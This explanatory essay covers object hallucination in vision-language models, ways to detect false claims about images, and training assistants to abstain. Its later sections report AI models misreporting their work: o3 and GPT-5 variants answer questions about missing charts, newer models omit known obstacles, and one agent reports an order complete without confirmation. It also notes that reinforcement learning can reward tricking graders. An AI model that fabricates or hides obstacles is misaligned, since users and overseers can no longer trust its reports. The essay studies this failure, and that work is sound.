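A blind person who is told "there may be a sink" often can't check the photograph as a sighted person could, so they depend more on the wording to judge how reliable the report is. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) give the example of a visually impaired person who relies on an assistant to tell apart medicines that look alike. If the assistant falsely reports that the right one is there, the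 person may take the wrong drug.

"This is probably your usual medicine" would be a poor warning, even with a well-calibrated 90% attached, because the 90% might come from a label the assistant could partly read or only from the fact that this medicine is usually on the shelf. If the assistant said "The box is the right colour, but the label is facing away", the person would know to turn the box round. The assistant can't produce that warning from the model's internal confidence alone, because a confidence score doesn't show which part of the image, if any, supports the claim. Ren, Gao and colleagues use a separate object detector to look for that support.

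The experiments compare a model's confidence with an answer key, so they don't show how people respond to either kind of sentence. A precise explanation could do harm if the model invents it. An assistant that can falsely report a sink can also falsely report that a label is facing away, and a blind user would have no easy way to tell.

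## Checking a statement against the image

A grounding check tests whether the image supports an answer, which a confidence score can't show. In most of these checks, a program splits the answer into claims, such as "there is a sink", looks for evidence of each one in the image, and then keeps, marks or removes the claim.

Suppose a set of captions contains 100 claims about objects, 15 of them false. A check that removes 80% of the false claims and 10% of the true ones would remove 12 false claims and 8 or 9 true ones, leaving 3 false claims among about 80. The share of false claims would fall from 15% to just under 4%, but about 40% of the removed claims would be true.

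The same check does much worse on a more accurate model. If only 3 of the 100 claims are false, it removes two or three false claims and about ten true ones, so about four in five deletions are mistakes. A cut-off chosen for the error-prone captions of 2023 could do more harm than good in a newer assistant.

### Asking a second model

External checks use a separate object detector or a second vision-language model. In *Woodpecker*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2023) describe what they believe is the first system to correct a multimodal model's answers this way. GPT-3.5 picks out the main objects in the answer and writes questions about their attributes. An object detector then counts each object, and a small question-answering model answers the attribute questions from the image. The system turns the results into statements such as "There is no sink". GPT-3.5 then rewrites the answer to match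 these statements and adds the coordinates of a box around each object it keeps.

Yin, Fu and colleagues tested Woodpecker on 50 photographs with POPE's questions about present, random absent and co-occurring absent objects. The table shows how often four models from 2023 said "yes" before and after correction, calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Random, absent | Co-occurring, absent | Present |
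|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 12% → 3% | 38% → 16% | 85% → 77% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 25% → 7% | 31% → 15% | 41% → 80% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71% → 5% | 84% → 17% | 97% → 79% |
| Otter | 47% → 5% | 58% → 13% | 91% → 79% |

The four models' rates differ widely before correction and are similar afterward, so the corrected answers come mostly from the detector. In another experiment, Yin, Fu and colleagues gave Woodpecker the output of a dummy model that always answers "yes", and 79% of the corrected answers were right.

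Even after correction, false "yes" answers are 8 to 13 points more common for co-occurring objects than for random ones, so the detector may have its own co-occurrence prior. But errors in POPE's labels could explain part of the gap, and 150 absent objects per condition is a small sample. Woodpecker also raised LLaVA's colour score from 78 to 155 out of 200, but its position score only from 53 to 55. The small gain on position is a serious limitation for newer models, whose captions often get spatial relations wrong.

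Ren, Gao and colleagues try to make the detector itself more reliable. They point out that its score varies with the wording of the query, and that background texture or an accompanying object can produce a high score by accident. Their method, Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification (SSAV), published in September 2026, therefore queries the detector four times per claim, for example with "sink", "a photo of sink", "an image containing sink" and "sink in the scene". For each query, the detector returns boxes with scores. The final score is

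$$S = \sqrt{S_{\text{semantic}} \times S_{\text{spatial}}}$$

The semantic part is the average of the best scores from the four queries. The spatial part multiplies three numbers: the share of queries whose best boxes fall in the same place, how closely those boxes overlap, and how clearly each one beats the runner-up.

Suppose the detector's best scores for "sink" average 0.30. If three of the four boxes land on the same basin, the three spatial numbers might be 0.75, 0.8 and 0.6, which gives a spatial score of 0.36 and a final score of 0.33. If the boxes are scattered around the kitchen, the detector average is still 0.30, but the first two spatial numbers drop to 0.25 under the method's rules and the final score is only 0.11.

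Ren, Gao and colleagues applied this to captions of 500 COCO photographs by LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. Of 1,531 claims with a clear answer, 373 were false. The score separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.846. Deleting the 464 claims that the method rejected lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 49.4% to 32.8%. Deleting the same number of claims at random lowered it to 43.4%, so random deletion would have produced more than a third of the improvement. Since only 373 claims were clearly false, at least 91 of the rejected claims were true or too ambiguous to judge.

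On POPE, the check raised LLaVA's accuracy on co-occurring objects from 79.9% to 83.1% but lowered it on random ones from 90.3% to 88.5%. In one set of questions about co-occurring objects, the best setting corrected 240 wrong answers but changed 109 right answers to wrong ones. The check is known to work less well on small or half-hidden objects, because the four queries may point to different places.

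The whole check added 0.37 seconds to the 2.36 seconds LLaVA needed to caption a photograph, or about 16%.

### Reading the model's own signals

Internal checks use numbers that the assistant already computes, so they don't need a second model. They do need access to the assistant's attention weights or internal state, so only the developer of a closed assistant can run them.

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, developed one such check at Los Alamos National Laboratory. When a decoder writes an object's name, it divides its attention among a start marker, the image, the user's request and the words it has already written. The Prelim Attention Score (PAS) is the share that goes to the words already written, averaged over the *H* attention heads in the decoder's first layer:

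$$\mathrm{PAS}(k) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j<k} A_h(k,j)$$

Here *k* is the position of the object's name, *j* runs over the earlier words of the caption, and *A* is the attention weight. A high score suggests that the earlier words, rather than the photograph, led the model to name the object. On two collections of photographs, PAS had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, MiniGPT-4 and Shikra, all from 2023. It doesn't require an extra run of the model, but it uses about two gigabytes of extra memory.

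The laboratory's June 2026 announcement, *Seeing Or Guessing?* (Clark, 2026), suggests that PAS could eventually support reliability checks for medical imaging and engineering diagrams. The published experiments cover only descriptions of everyday photographs.

A word late in a caption has more earlier words to attend to, so PAS may mostly measure position. Chen and colleagues tested this on six open models. PAS had an average AUROC of 0.812, compared with 0.805 for an object's position divided by the caption's length, which uses neither the image nor the words. They also deleted the sentences before an object or replaced them with filler unrelated to the image. Only deletion moves the object closer to the start of the caption. Comparing the two, they attributed about 98% of the change in PAS to position. When the models described the least obvious things first, checks that depend on position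 dropped to near chance.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues' own results also suggest this. In the first layer, low attention to the user's request detected false objects about as well as high attention to the caption did, with average AUROCs of 0.847 and 0.848. There is no obvious reason why attention to "Please help me describe the image" should reveal an invented sink, unless both scores depend on position.

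In April 2026, Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *HaloProbe*, proposed keeping position as evidence but estimating its contribution separately. One small network estimates the probability *g* that an object is real from its position and how often the caption mentions it. Another estimates a probability *f* from the attention in every head and the decoder's logits. It trains on equal numbers of real and false objects at each position, so it can't succeed by learning position alone. Bayes' rule combines the two:

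$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{1-f} \times \frac{g}{1-g}$$

Suppose *f* is 0.2 for "sink", so the internal signals are four-to-one evidence against it. If the word comes early, where 90% of mentioned objects are real, the odds that the sink is real are 9 × 1/4, or 2.25 to 1, which is a 69% chance. If it comes late, where 60% are real, the chance is 27%.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, HaloProbe had an AUROC of 0.935 and an accuracy of 90%. Calling every object real would have been about 84% accurate. The published figures imply that HaloProbe caught about 60% of the false objects and wrongly flagged about 4% of the real ones. Its accuracy fell to 62% on false objects that appear early and real ones that appear late, compared with 53% for a version trained in the ordinary way. Unlike the other checks here, it needs training on labelled captions.

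In the same work, Zohrabi and colleagues explain why attention to the image is a poor sign that an object is there. When they compared objects at the same position in the caption, false ones often received as much attention as real ones, or more. Earlier studies had found that real objects receive more attention on average, which happens because they tend to come early in the caption, when attention to the image is strongest. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, where a pattern that holds within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

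The spread of attention over the image may not be a reliable guide either. *Beyond the Global Scores* (2026) reports that attention is scattered for absent objects and concentrated for objects that are present, but Xu and colleagues had found it slightly more concentrated when a model reported something absent. Strong, focused attention can also land on a region that only resembles the object, as with the round ceramic patch that led LLaVA to report a bowl.

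### Separating visual support from expectation

Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues address the co-occurrence problem most directly in *VisER* (August 2026). They argue that other internal checks measure how strongly a model supports a word, but not whether that support comes from the image, so VisER combines two scores.

The first, visual evidence, measures how well the object fits the image and the request, and lowers the result if few image patches yield the object's name under the logit lens. The second, visual reliance, compares support from the image with support from the caption so far:

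$$\mathrm{VR} = \frac{S_{\text{image}}}{S_{\text{image}} + S_{\text{text}}}$$

*S*-text is the average similarity between the object's name and up to ten of the most closely related words already in the caption. *S*-image is the similarity between the model's internal state at the object's name and its states at the image patches, with more weight on patches that yield the name.

In one bathroom photograph, a model reported toothbrushes that weren't there. They suited the scene, so they could have passed on the first score, but their second score was low. In a picture of a skateboarder, poles and body movement gave a false "ski" high visual reliance, but the image held little evidence of an actual ski.

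VisER's AUROC was 0.862 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.801 for Qwen2.5-VL, a 2025 model. The published scores imply that, on a set with equal numbers of real and false objects, VisER caught about 82% of LLaVA's false objects but also rejected 25% of the real ones. That 25% is more than twice the rate of mistaken deletions in the worked example.

Hasanebrahimi and colleagues compared VisER with asking LLaVA whether each object was in the image. LLaVA again said "yes" to about 61% (by the same kind of calculation) of the objects it had falsely reported. The prior that affects a model's caption also affects its answers when it checks that caption. VisER was also somewhat faster, with checking taking 2.36 seconds compared with 3.19 for LLaVA.

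The separation is only partial. Replacing the photograph with a blank one lowered VisER's AUROC to 0.714 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 0.619 for the 13-billion-parameter version, but it should have fallen to about 0.5 if VisER depended entirely on the image. Position may explain some of the remaining performance above 0.5, but the experiments don't include it as a baseline. The text score measures similarity between words, which is only a rough proxy for how often the things they name appear together.

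### Changing the image and asking again

Comparison checks run the model again with the image removed or altered, and flag any claim that doesn't change. They can be applied to a finished answer, whereas contrastive decoding makes a similar comparison to choose each word. If no image arrived, the two runs are the same, and every visual detail in the answer is suspect.

Hoang-Xuan and colleagues tried this before settling on PAS. They replaced each COCO photograph with 80 others, chosen so that every kind of object appeared in at least one. They then measured how much the real photograph had raised the logit of the object's name above its average with the substitutes. This needs 80 extra runs of the model and did worse than PAS on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The table sets it beside the other checks for that model on COCO photographs:

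| Check | AUROC | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Position divided by caption length | 0.847 | None |
| PAS | 0.842 | About 2 GB of memory |
| SSAV | 0.846 | A second model and 16% more time |
| VisER | 0.862 | Calculations on the model's internal state |
| HaloProbe | 0.935 | Training on labelled captions |
| Comparison with 80 other photographs | 0.766 | 80 extra runs |

These scores come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little. For example, Hoang-Xuan and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.641 on this model for an older check called GLSim, while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 0.841.

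A comparison check can also reject true claims. As *Mirage Probes* notes, models' answers to questions about missing images are often correct, so an answer that stays the same without the image may be right. Suppose 80 of 100 kitchens have a sink, and a model reports a sink in all 80 and in 12 of the other 20. If it also says "yes" without a photograph, the check flags all 92 reports, although 80 of them are true.

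Measuring how much the image changes the probability of a statement would work better than checking only whether the answer changes. Without a photograph, the model might put the probability of a sink at 80%. A photograph that clearly shows a sink might raise that to 99%. If the model overweights its prior, a photograph of an unbroken counter might lower it only to 60%. The model would answer "yes" in both cases, but only the first photograph supports that answer.

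Noise offers a cheaper comparison than 80 photographs. Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, add a pattern of random noise to the image to make one copy and subtract the same pattern to make another. For each word, they record how far its logit drops in the two copies, *d*₁ and *d*₂, and compute

$$m = |d_1 + d_2| - |d_1 - d_2|$$

If "fork" loses 1.2 in one copy and 1.0 in the other, *m* is 2.0, which counts as visual support. If "shrimp" loses 0.3 in one and gains 0.4 in the other, *m* is −0.6. Liu and colleagues assume that words without visual support are equally likely to score above or below zero, which they acknowledge is an approximation. They use the number of strongly negative scores to estimate how many words with strongly positive scores are false, and set a cut-off that keeps the expected share of false words below a chosen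 limit.

The formula also ignores the direction of the change, so a word that gains 1.0 in both noisy copies scores 2.0, the same as one that loses 1.0 in both. This matters for co-occurrence priors because Leng and colleagues found that noise can make models report more of the objects that often accompany what is in the picture. A sink that is expected but absent could therefore score as well supported.

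Another option is to change the claim instead of the image. *Detecting Clinical Hallucinations in LVLMs via Counterfactual Visual Grounding Uncertainty* (2026) describes a check for medical images that looks for both the stated finding and an alternative that should be somewhere else, such as the right kidney instead of the left. A single score can be misleading if the image is poor or the checking model is weak, and the comparison is meant to guard against this. A similar test for kitchens could compare "sink" with another object that is just as common there, so that the scene would raise both scores about equally.

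### Deleting a claim or marking it

SSAV and one version of HaloProbe both remove doubtful objects without telling the user. That version of HaloProbe puts a dollar sign before each doubtful object, and GPT-5 then deletes the marked objects and smooths the sentence. This editing lowered the share of captions with an absent object from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for the 2025 model Qwen3-VL. A combined measure of precision and coverage of real objects hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come just from leaving things out.

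Editing a caption can make it more accurate but give the reader less information about what is in doubt. One of LLaVA's captions described a cake on a table with "several other items on the table, including a bowl, a cup, and a spoon". HaloProbe rejected the three named items, and the edited sentence reads "There are several other items on the table." The edit kept the vaguer claim based on those items, and the reader can't tell that anything was in doubt.

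No caption lists everything, so deleting an object from a general description matters mainly when the user wants to know about that object. A prospective tenant who reads a description with the sink deleted may conclude that the kitchen has none. If the tenant asks about the sink directly, the system can't just delete the claim. Woodpecker would turn a failed detection into "no", and the table above shows that this can make a model deny real objects. The answer "I couldn't confirm a sink in this photo" would be accurate whether the sink is absent, hidden or too small for the detector.

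In the example with 100 claims, marking would leave about 80 claims stated plainly and about 20 labelled as unconfirmed. Of those 20, 12 are false and 8 or 9 true, so the label would be a useful warning, and the reader would still learn about the true ones. If only 3 claims in 100 were false, four in five labelled claims would be true, and readers might learn to ignore the labels. A developer would then need a stricter cut-off for marking a claim, which would miss more false ones.

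A label also has to describe what the check did. "A separate detector found no microwave" identifies the source of the claim, which "there is no microwave" leaves out. Woodpecker's boxes serve a similar purpose for the claims it keeps, because a sighted user can look inside the box. They are of little use to a blind user, and a box around the wrong object could make a false report more convincing.

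Checking can make a claim more honest even when it leaves the wording unchanged. Suppose an assistant writes "the photo shows a sink" only because kitchens usually have one, and a detector then finds the sink. The original sentence was a guess, but the checked report depends on the image, because if someone erased the sink from the photo, the detector would probably not find one and the system would drop the claim. A check that mostly measures a word's position in the caption doesn't make the report depend on the image in this way, since erasing the sink would barely change the result.

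## Training assistants to abstain

A grounding check examines an answer the assistant has already written. Developers can also train the assistant to abstain when the image doesn't show enough to answer the question. How well this training works depends on how they score the answers.

### What a wrong answer costs

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models guess because their tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented details.

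If two models have the same knowledge, but one abstains when uncertain and the other guesses, the one that guesses scores higher on all nine benchmarks. A developer who selects models by those scores will therefore choose the one that guesses. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models that score answers during training. If reward models score long, confident answers above accurate ones, the model being trained learns to write detailed fabrications.

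Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and charging *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

$$E = p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. Take the blurred photograph of a kitchen, where the probability of a sink is 67%. With *t* at 0.75, the penalty is 3 points, and answering "yes" yields 2/3 − 3 × 1/3 = −1/3 on average, so the model should abstain. With *t* at 0.5, the penalty is one point and "yes" yields +1/3. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but its formula gives 3. At 2 points, the answer about the sink would exactly break even.)

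Exams such as older versions of the American SAT also took points off for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues go further by proposing that the question state the confidence threshold, because otherwise a model can't know how cautious to be. They also want the main benchmarks to use this rule, since a few separate hallucination tests won't outweigh all the others that reward guessing.

Results in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much the penalty matters. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions without images. The last three columns are calculated from the published rates, as points per 100 questions:

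| Model (2025) | Correct | Wrong | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 22 | −4 | −56 |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 54 | 8 | −84 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 55 | 15 | −65 |

Under ordinary grading, o4-mini scores slightly higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. Any real penalty for wrong answers reverses the order. With a 3-point penalty, a model that always answered "I don't know" would beat all four models. The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody told these models about a penalty, and they might have abstained more if someone had.

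### What the threshold leaves out

The rule works as intended only if the model's confidence is accurate. In the earlier example of an overweighted prior, the model put the chance of a sink at 60% when a sharp photograph of an unbroken counter made the correct figure 7%. With *t* at 0.5, the model would answer "yes". That answer would gain 0.2 points on average if the 60% were correct, but it would actually lose 0.86. With *t* at 0.75, the model would abstain and avoid a false report, but "no" would have been right 93% of the time and earned 0.72 points on average.

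Kalai and colleagues' main example is a person's birthday, which a model either learned in training or didn't. They treat errors that contradict the user's prompt as a separate type. For instance, when they asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", the 2024 model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten trials. Falsely reporting a sink in a clear photograph is closer to miscounting the letters than to getting a birthday wrong, because the input contains the answer.

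A well-calibrated model can satisfy the rule and still be dishonest. Suppose a tenant asks whether the kitchen in a photograph has a sink, but the photograph never arrives. If 80% of such kitchens have one, answering "yes" earns 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 points on average, so a threshold of 0.75 rewards the assistant for reporting a sink in a picture it doesn't have. The grader would also have to check whether the assistant claims to have seen the sink.

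### Rewarding an admission of failure

OpenAI's training for GPT-5 addresses this problem more directly, because the reward doesn't depend on how likely the guess is to be right. OpenAI defines deception as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". Reinforcement learning can encourage deception, since a model that tricks the grader gets the same reward as one that solves the task.

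OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that it could not fully complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In others, a web browser or another tool returned only errors. OpenAI also removed essential parts of some user requests, such as the image that a question was about.

OpenAI then compared the model with its predecessor, o3. One of the tests used CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers, with all the charts removed:

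| Test | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: deceptive responses | 47% | 17% |
| Broken browsing tool: deceptive responses | 61% | 11% |
| Missing charts: deceptive responses | 87% | 9% |
| AbstentionBench: abstained when it should have | 44% | 53% |

The missing-chart rate fell by nearly 90%, but the test closely resembles the training, because OpenAI made the training tasks by deleting content from requests and the test by deleting charts from questions. The result shows that a developer can largely train this behaviour out of a model, at least for cases like those it was trained on.

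AbstentionBench, by Kirichenko and colleagues, is less like the training. It contains questions that are underspecified, rest on a false premise or have no answer. The gain was only nine points, and gpt-5-thinking still answered almost half of the questions it should have declined. The published score is recall, which doesn't count refusals of questions that do have answers. The two models also differ in many ways besides this training, so we can't credit any improvement entirely to it.

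OpenAI's definition covers only some false reports. If a model concludes in its hidden reasoning that there is no chart but quotes a value from one in its answer, the answer misrepresents the reasoning. But if a co-occurrence prior leads the model to identify a sink that isn't in the image, its reasoning and answer will probably both mention the sink, so a grader looking for a mismatch between them would find none.

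### When the format rules out "I don't know"

The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, repeats the test and counts how often the model attempts an answer about a missing chart. It has separate rows for prompts with strict and lenient output requirements:

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
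| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

OpenAI explains that some prompts contained instructions such as "Only output an integer", and that GPT-5.2 followed them instead of abstaining. This accounts for much of the increase but not all of it, since GPT-5.2 was 54 points worse than GPT-5.1 with strict prompts and still 20 points worse with lenient ones. GPT-5.1's rate hardly depended on the format, so a model can learn to decline even when the instructions don't obviously allow it.

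A request for an integer puts the assistant in a difficult position, because a program that expects a number may crash if it receives a sentence, while a made-up number will pass through unnoticed. Ahmed and colleagues saw the same pressure to guess when they told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer directly. Developers can relieve some of this pressure by allowing a reply such as "no image" in the format. But Vohra's medical form allowed an empty diagnosis, and GPT-5.4 often filled it in anyway.

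Over the same period, OpenAI's estimate of how often its models deceived users in ordinary traffic fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.1 to 1.6% for GPT-5.2, based on monitors that read the model's reasoning. Missing images are presumably rare in ordinary traffic, so the overall rate can improve while this particular failure gets much worse.

Later system cards include little about how models respond when an image is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) lists no missing-image test. OpenAI forecasts that GPT-5.6 Sol will conceal uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5 and misrepresent completed work about 30% less often, but it based the forecast on replayed ChatGPT conversations and excluded any with images or other media. The section on deceiving users in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) lists two tests, one on coding and one with a broken search tool.

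OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November, and the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's summary that both new models were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The agent that reported an ink order as complete made a similar omission when it didn't mention that the page showed no confirmation. OpenAI has trained its models to admit failure since 2025, but they can still get worse at it from one release to the next.

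### Why the Stanford rates were higher

The 9% for gpt-5-thinking is far below the Stanford result, where models of the same year described missing images more than 60% of the time on average. Part of the difference is that the Stanford average includes models from Google and Anthropic, which may not have had comparable training.

The tests also counted different things. The Stanford judge could flag even general advice. In August 2025, OpenAI counted responses that its grader classed as deceptive, and by December it was counting attempts to answer. That change might explain some of the rise from 9% for gpt-5-thinking to 34% for GPT-5.1, so GPT-5.1 wasn't necessarily worse.

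The subject matter probably isn't the reason, because o3 gave deceptive answers about 87% of the missing charts, even though one might expect a model to invent a number on a chart less readily than a street scene.

Prompt wording had a large effect in both evaluations. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence raised most of the Stanford rates, and a fixed output format raised GPT-5.2's rate. The low figure for gpt-5-thinking comes from a test that matched its training, unlike the Stanford questions. A user can therefore learn little from a single missing-image rate without knowing the prompt and the scoring rule.

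### Questions that a picture cannot answer

A picture can be present and still not contain the answer. Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *MoHoBench*, a benchmark presented at the AAAI conference, tested 28 models on 12,158 questions of this sort about 2,334 images. Most of the images are COCO photographs. The questions come in four types, which they illustrate with a picture of elephants near water:

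- Context-dependent questions need information from outside the image, such as the main reason the elephants are gathering there.
- False-premise questions assume something the image contradicts, such as how the elephants keep warm in the snowy tundra.
- Subjective or philosophical questions ask for an opinion, such as whether the photograph evokes the interconnectedness of all living beings.
- Vague questions don't identify what they are about, as in "What is the color of the thing behind them?"

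On average, the models declined to answer 21.3% of the time. Llama-3.2-90B (2024) had the highest rate, 55.3%, and QVQ-72B (2024), a model of similar size, had the lowest, 7.4%. Among the models for which Zhu and colleagues compared size with abstention rate, size explained only about a fifth of the variation.

These rates understate how often the models decline such questions in general. Zhu and colleagues built the benchmark by putting a larger set of questions to five strong models, including GPT-4o and o1, and keeping only the questions that at least three of them tried to answer. Excluding the questions that most of the five declined lowers those models' rates in particular.

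The average also combines very different refusal rates for different types of question. On a sample of 1,000 questions, Zhu and colleagues found that five Llama and Qwen models declined, on average, 67% of the false-premise questions, 30% of the context-dependent ones, 12% of the vague ones and under 4% of the subjective ones. Subjective questions make up a third of the benchmark, and answering them seems the least objectionable. An assistant that says an elephant photograph evokes interconnectedness is giving an opinion without reporting anything that isn't in the picture.

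Questions with false premises are the most relevant to false reports. But a model could reject a question about elephants in a blizzard without looking at the picture, because general knowledge makes elephants there unlikely. A question about the logo on a baseball cap that isn't in the picture is harder to reject, because the rest of the scene makes a cap likely.

Zhu and colleagues also tested damaged images. Adding either of two kinds of noise lowered refusal rates in all five models, by between 1.4 and 8.4 points, although an honest model should abstain more as an image gets worse. They suggest that a noisy image still gives the model enough to create a false impression of understanding. A simpler possibility is that noise hides the details that would contradict a false premise. Refusal rates by question type under noise would help separate the two explanations, but Zhu and colleagues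 give that breakdown only for images with altered contrast.

### Nearly perfect refusal

Zhu and colleagues then trained three small open models to decline unanswerable questions. GPT-4o and o1 wrote the honest responses used as preferred examples, and the small models' own dishonest responses were the rejected examples. To limit excessive refusal, the team mixed in an equal number of examples from RLHF-V, a general dataset of preferences about image descriptions.

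The table shows two of the models after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the honest responses, and after direct preference optimisation (DPO). The "reason" score rates the quality of the model's explanations for its refusals from 1 to 10. MMMU is a set of academic questions with images.

| Model and training | Declined | Reason | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025), original | 28.9% | 6.99 | 50.9 |
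| Supervised fine-tuning | 98.9% | 3.10 | 49.8 |
| DPO | 83.0% | 6.20 | 50.6 |
| InternVL2.5-8B (2024), original | 13.1% | 5.10 | 53.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 95.7% | 3.32 | 51.4 |
| DPO | 96.9% | 4.88 | 52.6 |

A modest amount of training can clearly make a model decline such questions. After supervised fine-tuning, though, the refusals came with almost no explanation. The scoring guide gives a refusal without a reason 1 to 3, since it doesn't help a user who could take another photograph if they knew what was missing. DPO kept the explanations much closer to their original quality. Some decline in the score is expected, because the original models explained only the few refusals they made, which were probably the easy ones.

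### Refusing questions that have answers

Every question in MoHoBench is meant to be unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. MMMU is the only check on answerable questions, and it is a weak one because its questions are mostly multiple-choice problems from academic subjects. A model could learn to decline any open-ended question about a photograph without scoring any lower on MMMU. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often the trained models refuse answerable questions about the same photographs, such as how many elephants there are.

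A made-up example shows why that rate matters. Suppose users ask 1,000 questions about photographs, and 50 of them have no answer in the image. Training raises the refusal rate from 29% to 99% on those 50 questions, and from 1% to 10% on the other 950. The assistant now declines 35 more unanswerable questions and about 86 more answerable ones. If it would have got all 86 right, the threshold rule gives:

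| Penalty for a wrong answer | Gained by declining | Lost by declining | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 35 | 86 | −51 |
| 3 points | 105 | 86 | +19 |

This training is harmful when the penalty for a wrong answer is low, but useful when it is 3. A tourist asking about a statue might prefer the lower penalty, while a blind person checking medicine would want one higher than 3. But the blind user also loses more from each needless refusal, since they can't look for themselves.

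Assistants can abstain more often without needlessly refusing more often. When Huang and colleagues prompted GPT-5 to check instructions against the screen, it stopped far more often at contradictory screens, and its success on feasible tasks did not fall. However, a developer can remove a prompt that causes trouble, while training changes the model for every user.

### From a missing picture to a missing sink

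A missing image is much easier for a model to detect than a missing sink in a photo of a kitchen, because without an image the decoder's input contains no image vectors. A model could learn to decline when there is no image and still have just as strong a prior for sinks when it is given a photo.

Some transfer is plausible because OpenAI rewarded honesty about several kinds of obstacle, which might teach a general habit of checking for evidence before answering. In the coding test, gpt-5-thinking deceived less than o3 for 10 of 11 kinds of obstacle. But that test covered only coding, which was one of the settings OpenAI trained on.

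Evidence from models that are given a picture is mostly discouraging. The Antidote training method taught LLaVA-1.5 (2023) to reject questions about the logo on an absent cap, but it didn't help the model with neutral questions about absent objects. The skill didn't carry over even though these two tasks are more alike than noticing a missing photograph and noticing a missing sink. Training Hu and colleagues' phone agent on ordinary steps barely improved its response to altered screens, and only training on altered screens made a large difference.

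GPT-5 almost never stopped at contradictory screens when it wasn't prompted to check them. This also counts against the idea that training to abstain transfers broadly, since OpenAI had by then trained gpt-5-thinking to admit when it couldn't complete a task. But the agent may have continued because it was deferring to the user, so this isn't a clean test of transfer.

A model can also be fairly reliable about pictures it has but unreliable about missing ones. GPT-5.2 answered most questions about missing charts, yet Wang and colleagues found that it was hard to mislead with a false statement about a picture it did have. A model could just as conceivably be unreliable only about pictures it has, and a low missing-image rate wouldn't reveal this.

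Neither OpenAI's missing-image results nor MoHoBench directly tests whether training a model to decline when images are missing also reduces false reports of absent objects. An experimenter could test this by training one copy of a model to decline when images are missing and another on the same number of ordinary questions. Both copies would then answer neutral questions about photographs, asking about objects that are present, absent and unexpected, or absent but usual for the scene. If the training transfers, the first copy should less often report sinks that aren't there in kitchens, while still confirming visible ones. It should also say "no sink is visible" when the counter is in full view, and keep "I can't tell" for blurred photographs.
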